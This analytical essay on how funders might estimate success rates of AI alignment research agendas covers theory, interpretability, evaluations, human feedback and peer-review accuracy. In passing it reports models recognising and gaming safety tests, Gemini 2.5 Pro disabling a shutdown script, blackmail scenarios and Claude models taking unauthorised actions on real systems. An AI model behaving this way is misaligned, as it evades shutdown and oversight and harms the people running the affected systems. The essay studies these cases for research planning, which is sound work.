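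One MIRI employee later called the team "a slam dunk at the time" because many of its ideas had become foundational in discussions of agency, though an employee is not a neutral judge. *Understanding Trust Project Update*, by a researcher who works on decision theory and AI safety, reports funding for related work in 2025 and 2026. The theory is unfinished, other theorists have adopted parts of it, and there is no sign that anyone has used it to align a real system.

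That outcome doesn't show whether Dewey's 10 percent was right, because he gave it on the condition that the theory matured. It is also fairly weak evidence against theories of agency in general. A commenter on MIRI's 2024 update guessed that only 10 to 20 people had ever tried an original approach to alignment, and that many of them shared background assumptions. If one of those assumptions was wrong, their failures should count as closer to one failure than to 20.

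Dewey's preferred alternative was to train AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. AI companies now routinely use a version of this, training language models on human examples and ratings, and human feedback was the most common subject in Delaney and colleagues' count of company safety papers. But Dewey wanted people to endorse the reasoning itself, so that a very harmful decision could only come from a series of steps they had approved. Rewarding a model for answers people like, or for getting the right result, doesn't provide that assurance.

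MIRI never accepted the alternative as a solution. In 2020 its leaders were pessimistic about most other alignment proposals, and by 2024 they thought most of the field was avoiding the core difficulties. In their view, human feedback has been widely adopted but has not been decisive. Dewey might have agreed that the decisive part was unproven.

A large part of his 25 percent estimate for MIRI's theory came from the possibility that advanced AI wouldn't look much like the machine learning of the time. The strongest systems today are still large neural networks that learn from data, so a funder making the same estimate now should probably start lower.

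### Averaging over several classes

A funder can use a hierarchical prior to draw on both Dewey's class and Soares's, which makes the choice between them matter less.

This is easiest when one class is part of another. The builder's 20 kitchens, for example, include three in old houses, all of which were late. Adding ten cases at the builder's overall rate of 25 percent to those three gives 2.5 successes in 13, or 19 percent. The estimate drops only slightly because there are just three old-house cases.

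Complete descriptions of AI systems and basic science overlap, but neither contains the other. Here the funder can use a weighted average:

prior = w₁ × rate in class 1 + w₂ × rate in class 2

Each weight is the funder's probability that the agenda will turn out like the members of that class, so the weights add up to 1. Suppose the success rate is 3 percent in Dewey's class and 40 percent in Soares's, both invented numbers. Two funders who each use only one class, but not the same one, will start with estimates that differ by a factor of 13. If they use both classes, a funder who puts 75 percent of the weight on Dewey's will start at about 12 percent and one who puts 75 percent on Soares's will start at about 31 percent, which reduces the difference to a factor of 2.5.

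Results can then change the weights. Suppose a funder gives the two classes equal weight, which makes the prior 21.5 percent, and then four similar agendas fail. The chance of four failures in a row is 89 percent if the true success rate is 3 percent, but only 13 percent if it is 40 percent. The weight on Dewey's class therefore rises from 50 to 87 percent, and the prior for the next agenda falls to about 8 percent. The weights should move much less if the four failed for the same reason.

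The starting weights and the list of classes are still guesses. A funder who lists four kinds of failed theory and one kind of successful basic science, then weights them all equally, builds pessimism into the estimate without arguing for it. Averaging can also make an estimate worse when an agenda clearly belongs to one well-documented class, because mixing in a vaguely similar class adds error.

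The funder may not need to settle the weights. If an agenda is worth funding at any chance above 5 percent, then 12 and 31 percent lead to the same decision. Dewey's 10 percent was enough for him to support some of MIRI's work, so he and Soares disagreed less about whether to fund it than about how much. If the agenda is worth funding only above 20 percent, the decision depends on the weights, and the funder should say so.

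### Different maps and convenient labels

A funder who decides to judge an agenda by its category still has to choose a classification of the field. Arb Research's review uses seven broad categories. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) divides technical research on AI reliability and security into 20 categories and 105 smaller areas. It puts decision theory in the same category as formal verification, which means proving that a system meets a specification. Arb Research puts provable systems under safety by construction, separate from theory. A verification team would therefore be assigned the same success rate as decision theorists under the survey's classification, but not under Arb Research's.

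These differences give applicants some room to choose their category. O'Brien and colleagues list one area for how language models reason and another for analysing a model's internal features and circuits. A team that wants to trace the circuits a model uses to solve logic puzzles could honestly apply under either. In the survey's ranking of 76 areas, the first came 12th and the second 60th.

If a funder published the priors from the invented record, a theory team could pass its work off as evaluations and raise the funder's estimate of its odds of success 3.6-fold without changing its plans. The stars and daggers in Open Philanthropy's request for proposals would have given applicants a similar reason to word their proposals carefully.

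Relabelling also distorts the category's success rate for other teams. If ten relabelled theory agendas with an 8 percent success rate join ten evaluation agendas with a 60 percent success rate, the category's rate falls to 34 percent. Teams that really do evaluations would then start from a lower prior. Since results take years, the funder might make several rounds of grants before noticing.

A new label can reflect a real change. MIRI announced a machine learning agenda in 2016 alongside its theoretical one, and Open Philanthropy thought it might come to rate that work more highly. A funder can tell whether a new label reflects a real change by asking which step of the project is most likely to fail. If a team proposes a test for dangerous goals but needs a new theory of what a goal is before it can write the test, the relevant track record is that of theoretical work, whatever the proposal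 is called.

It is probably safer if the funder, not the applicant, assigns the class. But a reviewer who already likes a proposal can also pick a flattering class, so the funder should assign it before reviewers score the proposal.

### Expert ratings instead of counted outcomes

Where nobody has counted outcomes, a funder could ask experts to rate the categories. O'Brien and colleagues invited 515 researchers to do this, and 53 took part between December 2024 and March 2025. They rated only areas they knew about, on two scales from 1 to 5. "Importance" measured how strongly they agreed that solving an area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI. "Tractability" measured how strongly they agreed that an extra $10 million over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress. The survey multiplied the two averages to give each area a score out of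 25.

The experts preferred practical work. Their top-ranked area was forecasting which new capabilities appear as models grow, and six of the top ten involved better tests of dangerous capabilities. Traditional machine learning theory came last. Decision theory came 53rd, and embedded agency, which studies agents that are part of the world they reason about, came 59th. Iterated distillation and amplification, a training method associated with Christiano and probably the closest item to Dewey's preferred approach, ranked only slightly higher, at 47th.

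However, the top scores come from very few people. The winning area had four ratings for tractability and three for importance. All three importance ratings were 5, and an extra rating of 3 would have dropped the area to joint fourth. The adjusted scores below add five imaginary ratings at the median score of about 13.9, as BeerAdvocate did for its beer scores.

| Area | Rank | Number of ratings | Score | Adjusted score |
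|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting new capabilities | 1 | 3 to 4 | 21.3 | 16.9 |
| Tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | 2 | 3 | 20.2 | 16.3 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4 | 9 | 19.7 | 17.6 |
| Detecting hidden capabilities | 6 | 16 | 18.6 | 17.5 |
| Iterated distillation and amplification | 47 | 9 | 12.9 | 13.3 |
| Decision theory | 53 | 10 | 11.8 | 12.5 |
| Embedded agency | 59 | 11 | 11.0 | 11.9 |

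After the adjustment, monitoring AI agents ranks first and detecting hidden capabilities second. The theory of agents remains well below both, and its low scores are based on more ratings than the highest scores are. The survey therefore supports a general preference for practical work more strongly than any particular ranking of the top agendas.

Even that preference is hard to interpret, because different people rated different areas, each within their own field of expertise. If people who work on evaluations are more enthusiastic about their field than theorists are about theirs, evaluations will rank higher whatever their real prospects. O'Brien and colleagues couldn't check for this bias because the responses were anonymous. They also noted that their definition of tractability, which considers progress within two years, puts long-term work at a disadvantage, so a theory that needs ten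 years could be well worth pursuing and still deserve a low rating.

An average can also hide sharp disagreement. Twelve experts rated, from 1 to 5, how tractable it is to build AI systems that people can verify. The average was 3.3, but the standard deviation was 1.7, which is very large for that scale. Some of the experts thought the area very promising and others thought it nearly hopeless, so someone who sees only the average might mistake it for a mediocre area.

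The scores aren't probabilities of success either. "Agree" counts for twice as much as "disagree" on the scale, but that doesn't mean an area rated "agree" is twice as likely to succeed as one rated "disagree". A funder who wants a prior would have to ask for one directly, for example by asking how many of ten typical projects in an area will produce a method that AI developers use within five years. Unlike a rating of promise, that answer could later be compared with what happened.

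Until someone does this, a funder could reasonably use the survey to slightly lower the prior for theory and raise the prior for evaluations, but should then avoid counting the same opinions twice. If theory starts with a low prior because machine learning researchers dislike it, a lukewarm review from another machine learning researcher adds little new evidence. A detailed objection to a particular proof, or an enthusiastic review from someone who usually dislikes theory, would add much more.

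## What is known about success rates in alignment research

Expert ratings substitute for a count of how past projects turned out. The closest thing to such a count, *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021), covers only 23 grants. Nuño Sempere checked the outcomes of grants that the Long-Term Future Fund made in November 2018 and April 2019, after each grantee had had at least two years to produce something.

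| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Better than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As good as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Below what the fund hoped for | 3 | $80,000 |
| Unsuccessful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Too little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Eleven of the 23 grants did at least as well as expected. That is a success rate of 48 percent if the six grants with unknown outcomes count as failures, and 65 percent if they are excluded. Weighted by the amount of money granted, the rates are 41 and 63 percent. Sempere described a success rate of 30 to 40 percent, which is close to only the lowest of these figures.

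The table omits another five grants, worth $195,000, because Sempere had a possible conflict of interest. The success rate for all 28 grants could therefore be anywhere from 39 percent, if every unknown or excluded grant failed, to 79 percent, if they all succeeded.

Counting the unknowns as failures probably understates the success rate, because Sempere relied mostly on quick web searches and later learned that some of these grantees had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find. Excluding the unknowns probably overstates it, because people tend to publicise good results. Even with perfect information, 11 successes in 23 would be compatible with a long-run rate from about 29 to 67 percent.

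Sempere also rated projects against expectations, so a project could get a good rating by meeting low expectations. He gave the top rating to a $39,000 grant for Robert Miles's YouTube videos about alignment. The videos averaged about 20,000 views before the grant, and the nine Miles made in the next two years averaged 107,000. But Sempere thought the grant's value depended mostly on whether the videos produced researchers or donors or changed society more widely, which is hard to measure. A $50,000 grant to a community centre in Moscow did as well as expected, because it kept the centre open until the centre could support itself. Both grantees completed their work and other people used it, but neither project was an alignment agenda, so neither helps a funder compare theory with interpretability.

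Sempere wrote up every grant but kept that version private to spare the grantees' feelings, so nobody else can sort the grants into categories. Sorting them might not help much anyway, because 23 grants spread evenly over Arb Research's seven categories come to about three each. Adding ten cases at the overall rate, as in the invented record, would give the results of a three-grant category only 23 percent of the weight.

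Sempere observed that grantees who had already done the kind of work they applied to do seemed to do much better, which supports funders giving weight to a researcher's track record. However, experienced people probably also leave more traces online, which would make their grants look better to someone searching the web.

Newer sources mostly record what people funded or finished. The fund's payout report for May 2023 to March 2024, by Linchuan Zhang, Caleb Parikh and colleagues, covers 141 grants worth about $5.4 million. The grants were new, so judging their results would require a later follow-up, and 25 of the grantees asked for anonymity in the public reports. Arb Research's 2025 review lists each team's publications, including 14 from Google DeepMind. In two of those 14, the researchers explain that a line of work had disappointed them, yet counting publications as successes would include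 both.

### Interpretability after two changes of direction

Within about a year, the interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic both moved away from full reverse engineering, the category's most ambitious goal.

In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced the change at DeepMind in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. They were disappointed by how little progress anyone, including them, had made on full reverse engineering. Most existing methods also worked poorly on what the team now cared about, which was how large models behave when they reason at length and act in complicated environments. Meanwhile, models had begun to scheme, cheat and recognise tests, so researchers could study these problems directly. The team now picks a "proxy task", a measurable problem in a current model that resembles one they expect in future models, and tries the simplest methods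 first. It aims to find out within two weeks whether a new direction is working.

Sparse autoencoders were a large part of the disappointment. Researchers judged them by how few features they needed to describe an activation, and how closely an activation rebuilt from those features matched the original. The DeepMind team spent much of 2024 improving these scores, but later concluded that it had learned little from them. Nobody knew how useful a slightly better match was, though a perfect one would have been very useful.

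Researchers learned more about sparse autoencoders by testing them on practical tasks. If the features correspond to real concepts, a detector built from them should handle unfamiliar inputs better than other detectors do. *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks* (Smith, Rajamanoharan et al., 2025) tested this with a detector for harmful intent in users' prompts. The detector did worse than a linear probe, a simple detector that takes a weighted sum of the raw activations. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) likewise found that simple methods did about as well as sparse autoencoders at tasks such as spotting misleading patterns in data. Some researchers worked on both papers, so the results are not entirely independent.

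Nanda and colleagues still consider sparse autoencoders a powerful way to find things that nobody was looking for. For example, researchers used them to discover that a model has internal signals for whether it knows facts about a person or place. When researchers already know what they want to study, other methods work better. The team cut back its work on sparse autoencoders because the benefits didn't justify how much the field was investing in them. The agenda still counts as completed, but a reviewer would now have to decide whether it still counts as adopted after being partly abandoned.

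The DeepMind team's favourite example of success comes from Anthropic. When Anthropic ran its usual alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0 percent. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it behaved well when it noticed one. Anthropic's researchers measured how the model's internal activity differed between two contrasting prompts and used the difference as a "steering vector" for awareness of being tested. When they subtracted this vector while the model was running, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 percent.

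That is a clear case of adoption because it changed what a developer knew about a model before release. But it doesn't establish that the model misbehaves 8 percent of the time when it is unaware of a test. Steering can have side effects, and the measured rate depends on which vector the researchers pick. Several other vectors stopped the model from mentioning tests without making blackmail more likely.

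It is also unclear which category to credit. Interpretability researchers did the work, but Nanda and colleagues say it wasn't really mechanistic interpretability, because it required little understanding of how the model worked. The simple vector did at least as well as sparse autoencoders. In another project, the DeepMind team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. They read its written reasoning and suspected that conflicting instructions had confused it. Once they told it that shutting down took priority over its task, it always complied. A funder who sorts by team would count this as a success for interpretability, but one who sorts by method would not, because the researchers never looked inside the model.

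*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) describes a similar shift at Anthropic. The team had historically focused on a long-term effort to understand networks fully. It now concentrates on work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, but the team changed its focus in large part because other work became more urgent. Models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading what they write catches less. Anthropic has also had to investigate incidents in which its models attacked real computer systems, and these investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking".

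Lindsey reports that Anthropic now runs monitors on models in use that are based on tools for translating a model's internal activity into text, though these aren't reliable enough to be the main safeguard. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one such tool. One copy of a model learns to describe an activation in words, and another learns to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The more accurate the reconstruction, the more information the description must contain. The training doesn't directly reward true or readable descriptions, but the descriptions became more informative as it went on. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, the tool revealed cases where the model's output didn't mention its belief that it was being tested. The adoption reported so far is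 by the company that invented the tool, which is weaker evidence of success than adoption by a competitor would be.

The two changes of direction are some evidence against full reverse engineering, but weaker evidence than two independent failures would be, because the teams follow each other's work closely. Researchers can also leave a promising agenda to meet urgent demands. Nanda and colleagues don't rule out that the ambitious version would work with more time and money.

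An agenda judged a failure could later turn out to be a success. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata argues that the field gave up on studying networks directly because it misread some early evidence. Researchers had found single neurons that responded to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. They concluded that networks pack concepts together arbitrarily, so they turned to sparse autoencoders to unpack them. Cammarata attributes the early evidence to weak tools and ordinary design problems in one early image model. Almost no neurons in that model's last layer made sense, but with later design improvements, 99 to 100 percent of them are easy to interpret. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and he works for Goodfire, an interpretability company that would benefit if it were true. If it holds up, it was too early in 2026 to record reverse engineering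 as a failure.

### Two theory agendas that are still unfinished

ARC's progress is easier to judge than that of most theory groups, because Michael Winer has set out what its plan still needs. The plan is meant for catastrophes too rare for ordinary testing to catch. A million tests without a catastrophe only show, with 95 percent confidence, that the rate is below about three in a million, so a model that answers a billion requests could still cause thousands of catastrophes.

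ARC's algorithm starts with the known distribution of the inputs, calculates the average, the spread and some finer statistics of the first layer's activity, and uses them to calculate the same statistics for the next layer. The full plan is to watch a model during training, feed the structure that training creates into an estimator of this kind, and train the model until the estimated risk of catastrophe is low enough.

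| What the plan needs | State of the work in 2026 |
|---|---|
| An estimator at least as good as sampling | Works for simple random networks |
| A way to find the structure that training adds and use it in the estimator | No non-trivial case that ARC fully understands |
| A way to handle real-world inputs | A set of defined questions that ARC has hardly started on |
| A mathematical definition of the behaviour to aim for | Very little recent work |
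| A test of whether an output looks good for the right reasons (optional) | No precise statement yet, and mostly on hold |

ARC therefore has a partial result on one of the four things it needs. If each of the other three had an independent 50 percent chance of working out, the chance that all three would is 12.5 percent. At 30 percent each, it is under 3 percent. These probabilities are invented to illustrate how far a good first result is from a decisive one.

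ARC's plan to watch training could also limit adoption, because a method that needs access to training is harder for outsiders to demonstrate than one that works on a finished model. ARC wants to watch training because most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. If training could scramble a network like that, studying the finished network would be hopeless.

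The learning-theoretic agenda is an attempt to build a mathematical theory of learning agents that could support alignment. Its founder, Vanessa Kosoy, first described it in 2018 and updated the description in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023). One prominent part is infra-Bayesianism, in which an agent that doesn't know the right probabilities works with a set of possible probability distributions instead of picking one. Researchers then try to prove "regret bounds", which limit how much worse a learner can do than the best strategy available to it.

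Work has continued steadily since then, and the later publications that Kosoy lists include regret bounds for decisions under this kind of uncertainty, a study of learners that may give several answers at once, and a master's thesis on a simplified choice problem. Kosoy thought the thesis made infra-Bayesianism look more viable. These are completed results about idealised learners, and to be decisive, the agenda would also have to connect them to systems that people build. Confusion about what the mathematics is for is also an obstacle to adoption. Kosoy wrote the 2023 account partly because of this confusion and the repeated need to explain the purpose in private conversations.

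MIRI's leaders have said that their private research programme largely failed. Nobody can yet judge the other two theoretical agendas, ARC's and the learning-theoretic agenda. Their slow progress doesn't show that they are wrong, so it would be a mistake to count them as failures too.

### Evaluations: widely used, but often hard to interpret

Developers routinely test their models for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour before release, and publish the results. Evaluations have a better record of adoption than theory or interpretability. But a test helps only if models that pass it are safer than models that fail.

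Claude Sonnet 4.5's score of 0 percent is a warning that tests can be complete and in use but still give a misleading result. The problem may get harder to spot, because a model can recognise a test without writing that down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without spelling out its reasoning, and OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than an earlier model's.

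Another problem is that a safety test may mostly measure how capable a model is. In *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues (2024) compared dozens of chat models' scores on common safety benchmarks with the models' general capability and training compute. Many of the safety scores correlated closely with capability. A company could then build a bigger model, as it would have done anyway, and present the higher score as progress on safety. If a score improves whenever models get more capable, a grant to improve it may add little. Ren and colleagues also point out that a low correlation with capability doesn't make a benchmark good. A test that gave random scores would have a correlation of about zero with everything.

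Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. Benchmarks that measure the same thing should rank models in roughly the same order, but those for the same safety concept often produced rankings with little in common. Some of these benchmarks may be bad, or their designers may have meant different things by a word like "bias". The accuracy score on BBQ, a bias test, produced rankings closer to those of reasoning tests than to those of other bias tests. Companies often report BBQ accuracy as their only bias score when they release a model, so it is a success by adoption even though it may be measuring something other than bias.

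Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined four benchmarks for AI agents, using up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. Of the 18 models they could compare on three of the benchmarks, the small model Llama 3.1 8B scored as the safest on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. On R-Judge, where models judge whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe, the same model was the worst at recognising harmless records, getting only 4 percent right. AgentHarm's main score doesn't separate refusing a task from failing at it, so a model could probably look safe by being incompetent.

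R-Judge has a flaw in its headline score, called F1, which combines two measures. Recall is the share of unsafe records that the model flags, and precision is the share of flagged records that really are unsafe. If a fraction p of the records are unsafe, a model that answers "unsafe" every time has a recall of 1 and a precision of p, so

F1 = 2p / (1 + p)

In R-Judge, 52.7 percent of the records are unsafe, so the useless strategy of labeling every record unsafe gets an F1 score of 0.69. Five of the 21 models with valid results scored lower, though all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

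The link to capability also depended on how models were scored. Wang and colleagues measured it with a rank correlation, which is 1 if two tests put the models in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. The correlation between R-Judge and a general knowledge test was 0.71 when they scored models on both safe and unsafe records, but only 0.16 on the safe records alone. In fictional scenarios where a model could blackmail someone or leak information, the more knowledgeable models tended to behave worse. So many safety benchmarks just track capability, but not all of them do.

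These problems are common. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found significant shortcomings in both the measurements and the ideas of risk behind them (*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, 2026). According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, results depend so much on the exact examples and prompts that it is hard to show with confidence that a system can't do something dangerous. Tests in this category are often meant to rule out dangerous behaviour, so it is hard for them to be decisive.

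### Human feedback: adopted everywhere, with failures left over

Training on human feedback is the clearest success by adoption, since the companies behind the major chatbots all use some version of it. It is harder to say whether it solved the part of alignment it was meant to solve, because people have defined that part differently. The method has done very well if the aim was a chatbot that usually understands what people want and tries to help, but its success is less clear if the aim was an agent that never does serious harm while pursuing a task.

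In the summer of 2026, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute disclosed incidents in which Claude models took unauthorised actions against real systems during cybersecurity tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic attributed these partly to its own poor security and partly to two alignment problems, motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. The models were deliberately run without their usual cyber safeguards, so the incidents don't show how often a released model would do this. A funder also can't infer from them how much human feedback contributed, because developers combine it with other kinds of training, including rewards for finishing tasks, which might encourage this behaviour.

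Experts disagree about how much of the alignment problem is left. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* describes a group of researchers who think current methods have solved most of it. One of them is David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. In January 2026, before the summer's incidents, Dalrymple lowered their own estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from between 40 and 50 percent to between 5 and 8 percent, even assuming no more progress on alignment. Anyone scoring the agenda as decisive or not would have to take a side in this disagreement.

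Even a spectacular success counts as only one case. If human feedback had been the only past agenda in its category, the formula that adds ten cases with a 31 percent success rate would give the next agenda a prior of 37 percent.

### Why these cases don't make a base rate

Someone who wanted a number anyway might score the agendas like this.

| Agenda | Completed | Adopted | Decisive |
|---|---|---|---|
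| Full reverse engineering | No | No | No |
| Sparse autoencoders | Yes | Yes, then partly dropped | No |
| Translating internal activity into text | Yes | Yes, at Anthropic | Not so far |
| ARC's estimators | In part | No | Not so far |
| Learning-theoretic agenda | In part | Only by other theorists | Not so far |
| Safety benchmarks | Yes | Yes | No |
| Human feedback | Yes | Yes | Disputed |

Four of the seven agendas in the table were completed and adopted, and none was clearly decisive. The agendas were chosen because they are well known, and agendas often become well known by being adopted. Those that stop after two papers rarely get a long retrospective. The rate among all agendas could therefore be much lower than four in seven, but the table can't show how much lower.

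Seven cases would be too few even if someone had picked them at random. Suppose 30 percent of interpretability agendas and 60 percent of evaluation agendas succeed. A researcher would need about 42 finished agendas in each category to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level. Arb Research's map has 14 interpretability agendas and 12 evaluation agendas, most of them unfinished.

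Wang and colleagues showed how small samples can mislead. Among the first seven models they tested, those that were better at recognising harmless records seemed to be worse at refusing harmful tasks, with a rank correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. About a quarter of random groups of seven drawn from those 18 had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. A funder should be equally suspicious of a striking difference between two categories after only seven agendas.

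Delays also bias success rates, and a larger sample wouldn't remove this bias. Suppose that 40 percent of theory agendas eventually succeed, but only a quarter of those successes arrive within five years, while 20 percent of evaluation agendas succeed, all within five years. A reviewer at the five-year mark would find success rates of 10 percent for theory and 20 percent for evaluations, and would wrongly rank evaluations higher. Comparing agendas of the same age doesn't fix this, because the two categories take different amounts of time to succeed. The reviewer can mark unfinished theory agendas as undecided, as seems right for ARC, but then has very few results left to count.

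Researchers also tend to change direction before anyone can call their agenda a failure. If two of ten agendas succeed, three clearly fail and five are dropped for something better, the success rate is 20 percent if the dropped ones count as failures and 40 percent if they are excluded. Neither figure is obviously correct, because a team that drops an agenda often has good evidence that it wasn't working but may just have found more urgent work, as Anthropic's interpretability team partly did. The measure of success can change along with the direction. DeepMind's team once judged sparse autoencoders by how well they rebuilt activations, which they did well enough to pass, but now judges them by whether they help with a task, which they mostly failed to do.

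Reviewers could judge success more easily if researchers stated their goals in advance. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of building, by January 1, 2027, an automated way to find jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. The system had to perform at least as well as all the outside participants in the company's reward programme combined. Anthropic said it had "moderate confidence" of success and, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), met the goal on October 6. A few hundred records like this would allow someone to calculate a completion rate. However, the company chose the goal, judged the result and can revise its goals, so a reviewer would have to count revised goals as well. The company would also need to state its confidence as a number before anyone could check it.

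The hardest gap to fill is work that nobody funded. The Long-Term Future Fund accepted 159 of 825 applications in the period that Zhang and colleagues cover. Some of the other 666 applicants may have found money elsewhere or worked unpaid, but a project that never happened has no outcome. The known success rates therefore describe proposals that a funder had already selected. If a funder sets a higher bar for theory than for evaluations, the few theory proposals that get through should be unusually good, and their success rate will overstate how well a typical theory proposal would do.

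A low prior can also prevent a funder from gathering the evidence that would correct it. Suppose that 30 percent of theory agendas would succeed, but a funder believes that only 10 percent would, and gives that belief the weight of ten cases. If the funder requires at least a 15 percent chance of success, it will reject every theory agenda that isn't exceptional and learn almost nothing about the ones it rejects, so it could keep believing the 10 percent figure for decades. If it instead funded ten ordinary theory agendas, three would succeed on average, which would raise its estimate to 20 percent. Two successes would be enough to reach the 15 percent bar, and the chance of getting at least two is about 85 percent.

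The opposite mistake, overrating a category, tends to correct itself. A funder that believes 40 percent of a category's agendas succeed, when only 10 percent do, will keep funding them and seeing most of them fail. After 20 agendas and two successes, its estimate will have dropped to 20 percent. Over time, funders who track results should therefore be more likely to underrate a neglected category than to overrate a popular one.

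Testing a category that a funder doubts needn't cost much. The Long-Term Future Fund's average grant in that payout report was about $38,000, so ten grants to such a category would have used about 7 percent of the money it paid out in those 11 months. Grants of that size might be too small to give a theory agenda a fair trial, and some of the results would take years. The funder would also have to decide beforehand what counts as success, and check later whether the grants met that standard.

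## How well experts and forecasters predict research outcomes

Because so few agendas have finished, a funder might rely on expert reviewers instead of base rates. The better reviewers are at telling good proposals from bad ones, the less an agenda's category matters. Nobody seems to have measured how well reviewers judge alignment proposals, but researchers have studied reviewers in medicine and machine learning, and a few funders have tracked the accuracy of their own predictions.

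### Review scores at the NIH

Panels of scientists score grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research. Each application gets a percentile, where a lower number is better. In 2015 the economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha compared these percentiles with the publications and citations from more than 130,000 grants funded from 1980 to 2008. Grants with scores one standard deviation worse, or about 10 percentile points, had roughly 15 percent fewer citations and 7 percent fewer publications.

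Those figures compare grants from the same year and field, awarded to applicants with similar publication records, training and institutions. When Li and Agha didn't adjust for the applicants' records and backgrounds, the difference in citations was about 20 percent. So most of what the scores predicted wasn't already on the applicant's CV, and a funder who has used the researcher's track record to set the prior can still learn something from a review.

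The scores were far from precise, though. *What does peer review know?* reports that a proposal with a top score was only twice as likely as one at the 10th percentile to lead to a paper among the most-cited 0.1 percent. Clancy would have expected more like ten times as likely if reviewers were accurate.

Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, were more pessimistic. They reanalysed only the 102,740 grants from the same set that scored in the top 20 percent, because the NIH now rarely funds anything lower. They split these into a more-cited half and a less-cited half and measured discrimination by the area under the curve, which is the chance that a random grant from the more-cited half has a better score than a random grant from the other half. This is 0.5 for a useless score and 1 for a perfect one. For the NIH's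 scores it was 0.54. Of the 1,987 grants with the best possible percentile, 334 produced no citations.

The two studies agree more than they seem to. Citations vary enormously between grants, with a median of 116 and a mean of 291 in Li and Agha's data. If citations follow a log-normal distribution with that median and mean, a 15 percent difference per standard deviation implies a discrimination of about 0.55. A sample of 130,000 grants is large enough to show even a link that weak clearly. Clancy prefers Li and Agha's analysis because it suits highly skewed data better, but thinks both studies show that the scores aren't very informative.

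Fang and colleagues suggested that reviewers identify the best 20 percent of applications and that the NIH fund some of those at random. New Zealand's Health Research Council already used a lottery for one of its grant programmes.

### From reviewer accuracy to a likelihood ratio

To use a figure like 0.54, a funder has to turn it into a likelihood ratio. Suppose the scores of agendas that will succeed and of agendas that will fail both follow bell curves with the same standard deviation, and the successes score higher on average by d standard deviations. The difference between a random success's score and a random failure's score then has a mean of d and a standard deviation of √2, so

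discrimination = Φ(d / √2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. A discrimination of 0.54 gives d = 0.14, so the two curves overlap almost completely. Dividing the height of one curve by the height of the other, at a score x standard deviations above the point midway between their averages, gives

likelihood ratio = e^(d·x)

A score one standard deviation above average therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1.15. That raises the 19 percent prior for theory in the invented record to 21 percent.

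| Discrimination | Likelihood ratio of a score one standard deviation above average | A 19% prior becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.54 | 1.15 | 21% |
| 0.60 | 1.4 | 25% |
| 0.70 | 2.1 | 33% |
| 0.78 | 3.0 | 41% |
| 0.95 | 10 | 71% |

The earlier examples used endorsements with likelihood ratios of 3 and 10, which would require much better reviewers than the NIH seems to have. With a discrimination of 0.54, a theory proposal would have to score nine standard deviations above average to make up the 3.6-fold gap in prior odds with an average evaluation proposal, which would practically never happen. With a discrimination of 0.70, it would need to score less than two standard deviations above average, and about one proposal in 24 would score high enough.

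So if 0.54 is the right number, the category should decide almost everything. There are good reasons to think it is too low.

### How selection hides reviewers' skill

*Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores* (Lindner and Nakamura, 2015) gives an example from pilot training. Scores on a screening test had a correlation of 0.64 with whether trainees completed the course. Among the 13 percent of applicants with the best scores, the correlation was only 0.18. The test was just as good, but selecting the top scorers had excluded nearly everyone whose score predicted failure, and the remaining trainees differed mostly in ways the test didn't measure.

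Studies of funded grants have the same problem. Lindner and Nakamura examined new NIH applications from 2007 and 2008. The NIH funded about 17 percent of them, and 97 percent of the funded ones had scores in the top 30 percent. If reviewers are good at spotting hopeless proposals, data on funded grants can't show it, because nobody carried out the hopeless ones.

By a rough estimate, including the missing 80 percent of applications would raise the discrimination from 0.54 to about 0.58, if the underlying scores follow a bell curve and a given difference in scores means as much among weak applications as among strong ones. A score one standard deviation above average would then have a likelihood ratio of about 1.35, which would raise the 19 percent prior to 24 percent. The true discrimination could be higher, since even Fang and colleagues accept that reviewers can tell sound applications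 from seriously flawed ones.

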